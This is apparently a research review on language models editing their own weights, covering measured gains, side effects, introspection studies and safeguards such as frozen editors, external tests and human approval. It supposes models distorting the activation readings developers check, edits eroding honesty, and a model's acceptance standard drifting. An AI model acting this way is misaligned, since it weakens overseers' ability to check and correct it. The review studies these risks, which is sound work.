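In Fan and colleagues' eight sessions, no edited model went on to edit itself. *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested repeated self-editing with Qwen3.8-27B and a system called SelfWrite. In each generation, the current model answers 500 new mathematics problems and then writes eight candidate edits in separate sessions. A program scores each candidate on 500 hidden problems, with four answers per problem. The best candidate becomes part of the model if it beats the current version, and the new model writes the next edits.

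The gains on the hidden problems over five generations were 1.20, 0.50, 0.10, 0.70 and 0 percentage points, totaling 2.50. The gain of 0.10 is two more right answers out of 2,000. In the fifth generation, none of the eight candidates beat the current model. On 500 other problems, which played no part in the selection, accuracy rose by only 1.45 points, from 76.30% to 77.75%.

The first total is higher partly because each measured gain is the true gain plus an error, and the edit with the highest measured gain is likely to have a favourable error. If all eight edits have a true gain of zero, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ, the best edit will appear to gain 1.42σ on average. With a σ of 0.7 points, roughly the standard error in Fan and colleagues' test of 490 problems, that is about one point.

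The error can come from lucky answers or from an edit that happens to suit these particular problems. SelfWrite used the same hidden problems in all five generations, so error from such edits could build up. Later progress may also have been harder to detect, because new candidates had to beat a model chosen partly for a lucky score.

The 1.45-point gain doesn't have this bias, but Zhang and Li give no margin of error for it. The gain is about twice the standard error in Fan and colleagues' test, so it is probably real but hard to measure precisely. It doesn't show that a self-edited model is a better editor than the original, because Zhang and Li did not compare the two on the same task.

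### Foresight or trial and error

The models that wrote their own weights mostly found useful edits by testing. The 27B model's first idea, to change the layers where its hidden states differed most, was wrong. It withdrew from most of its sessions with a final check. SelfWrite needed eight candidates to find each useful edit. Neither team asked its model to predict the size of a gain before each test, so we can't score the models' forecasts directly.

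A third experiment shows the same pattern. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), a 27B model carried out household tasks in a text simulation, such as cooling a mug and putting it in a cabinet. Between "days" of work, the model spent a "night" trying to improve its weights. On the second night, it first edited the wrong place and then pushed in the wrong direction. It reversed the sign after a test and eventually kept an edit that raised its success rate on new tasks from 41.6% to 45.2%. It withdrew on the other three nights.

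An edit that improves average performance can also make the model worse at some tasks. With the edit, the model completed 60% of the household tasks more often and 29% of them less often. Some of these differences are due to chance, since each task had only 48 trials.

Most possible side effects went unmeasured. Fan and colleagues tested the 27B model's edits to its own weights only on mathematics, and so did Zhang and Li. They checked the repair of the damaged copy more widely and found that it also restored most of the model's accuracy on image tasks.

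The time-step edit may well have a hidden side effect. According to the 27B model, the edit makes the linear-attention layers' memory fade faster, so that long reasoning gets stuck less often. The same change might make the model worse at recalling the first pages of a long contract. An edit that shortens reasoning could also affect refusals or honesty. SEAL has a further risk because training data on one subject can change behaviour on others, as in emergent misalignment.

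### Can models predict their own behaviour?

A model that edits its own weights would need fewer tests if it had good self-knowledge, but the evidence that models have it is mixed. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark and Hunter and colleagues' experiments, models were poor at forecasting how training would change their own behaviour. The models that forecast their own behaviour in the benchmark were weaker than the other forecasters, so they may have done badly because they are poor forecasters in general rather than because they lack self-knowledge.

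*Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers, and they became much better at it. The paper doesn't claim that this skill depends on the models having special access to their own workings.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found evidence that models have special access to their own internal workings, because they learned to explain those workings better than other models could, even more capable ones. In one task, models had to describe what happens when researchers replace part of their hidden states. This is closer to predicting a self-edit than answering questions about prompts is, but changing a hidden state may have different effects from changing the weights.

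Another problem with training a model to predict itself is that the training changes the model. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) trained models to predict a measure of how readily they agree. Their predictions of their original behaviour improved greatly, but the training also changed that behaviour. Scoring the predictions against the old behaviour therefore overstates how well the trained model predicts its current behaviour. In another test, predictions improved partly because training had made the model more like other models, and so easier to predict even without consulting it.

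Models may also be too optimistic about improvement. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), leading language models forecast how scores would change during a run and did no better overall than a rule that assumes no further change. Where scores had levelled off, the models predicted gains that did not occur.

### Noticing and adjusting hidden states

A model that could notice changes in its own hidden states might warn a developer about side effects that no test covers. Researchers test for this by adding a steering vector for a concept to the hidden states and asking the model whether it detects an injected thought. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from this and other experiments that models have some ability to recognise concepts in their own hidden states.

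In small models, an apparent success can come from a general shift toward answering "yes". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) included unrelated control questions and found that the injected vector made "yes" more likely for those too. This shift explained the whole effect. The study did not test larger models, where the shift may not explain the results.

Noticing a change is also easier than identifying it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) injected vectors for 821 concepts and scored separately whether the model reported a change and whether it named the right concept. Detecting a change did not depend on recognising its content. Stronger injections also made the answers less coherent. A warning that something has changed would be useful to a developer, but wouldn't show whether the change affects honesty or only style.

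Researchers have also asked models to adjust their hidden states. A model can do this indirectly by writing sentences that produce the requested states. To rule this out, *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (2025) also tested models on randomly chosen sentences. Models could still sometimes shift their hidden states, but much less than when they wrote the sentences themselves, and hardly at all in early layers.

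*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) compared how well a model and an equally capable outside writer could control the model's activations. A model that does better than the outsider must be using its own hidden states in some way, and the study found only limited control of this kind. With strong control, a model might learn to correct itself without changing any weights, but it could also distort the readings that developers use to check it.

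### When the judge changes

There is an argument that self-edits are especially hard to predict:

1. To foresee what an edit will do, the editor must understand the model.
2. In a self-edit, the editor and the model are the same, so a flaw in the model may also impair its judgement.
3. An edit that the model accepts may change how it judges the next one.
4. Small mistakes can therefore build up over many edits, even if each edit looked good to the model that accepted it.

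A model needs to understand its weights to forecast the effects of an edit without testing it. An editor can also improve a model by trial and error, as the 27B model did, but this reveals only the effects that its tests measure.

The 9B model wrote a harmful edit and then judged the results badly, which is a clear example of a shared weakness. An outside editor can have the same weaknesses, especially if it was trained on similar data, but a developer can at least choose one that doesn't share a known fault. The damaged copy, for example, could hardly have written working code, so its editor ran on undamaged weights.

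Here is an invented example of how an edit could change the judge. A model accepts an edit if

change in accuracy + w × change in confidence > 0

where confidence is how sure the answers sound, and w is how much the model cares about it. One proposed edit lowers accuracy by 1 point and raises confidence by 4. If w is 0.2, the total is −0.2 and the model rejects the edit. But if an earlier edit had raised w to 0.3, the total would be +0.2 and the model would accept it. A developer who tested only accuracy after the earlier edit might have found nothing wrong.

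There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. In SelfWrite, the edited model wrote the next edits but didn't decide which to accept. In the household experiment, the edited model made this decision on the third and fourth nights. It withdrew the proposed edit both times, once because an improvement in its practice tests had disappeared on reserved tasks. This is reassuring, but the evidence is only two decisions by a model that had been edited once.

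The closest larger test, *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026), let six models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts, rather than their weights, and decide when to stop. GPT-4o accepted 243 of its 252 drafts. In one run, it was still making changes after 101 rounds, some of which only replaced adjectives, such as "Enhanced" with "Unbounded". Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 25 of its 88 drafts and always stopped by itself.

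Stroganov also had the models compare answers written under older and newer prompts. A model favoured the same side overall whether it judged under one of its own rewritten prompts or without a prompt, so the rewriting did not seem to have changed its standards much. GPT-4o's endless revisions seem to come more from lenient judging than from a change in standards. The prompts also kept mentioning values such as honesty, but Stroganov points out that this measures the prompts' wording, not the models' behaviour.

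### Keeping the judge outside

The simplest protection is to freeze the editor. In Fan and colleagues' mathematics sessions, the original model made every decision, so an accepted edit could not affect the next decision. A developer would lose any benefit from a better editor, but SelfWrite hasn't shown such a benefit. However, a frozen editor keeps its original blind spots, and its knowledge of the model may become outdated as edits accumulate.

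External tests are another protection. SelfWrite accepts an edit only if a fixed program measures an improvement on hidden problems, regardless of the model's own assessment. Such a test can't change as the model changes, but it can miss flaws, as OpenAI's tests missed sycophancy in GPT-4o. It also becomes less reliable when a developer uses it to choose among many edits, so the final evaluation needs new problems.

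The Gödel machine, an older theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Fan and colleagues replace the proof with paired tests, which estimate a change's effect only on the problems they sample.

SelfWrite also limits the size of each edit. The change to a matrix can have a rank of at most 64, and its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) can be at most 10% of the matrix's own. This would prevent a single huge change like those that ruined models after some ROME edits. But the limit applies to each edit separately, so five edits in the same direction could change a matrix by up to 61% of its original size (1.1⁵ − 1). A small change can also have a large effect, as when Astra stopped many of Qwen's loops by changing 0.016% of its weights.

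Finally, a developer can undo an edit. Zhang and Li store each one as a short program and a small set of numbers, so anyone can inspect or remove it. Restoring an earlier version of the whole model is safe if that version was acceptable. Removing an early edit but keeping later ones is riskier, because the later ones were designed for a model that included it, and the remaining combination may never have been tested.

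Undoing an edit also depends on someone noticing the problem. Fan and colleagues recommend that people evaluate every self-edited model for safety as well as task performance, and that a person approve it before use.
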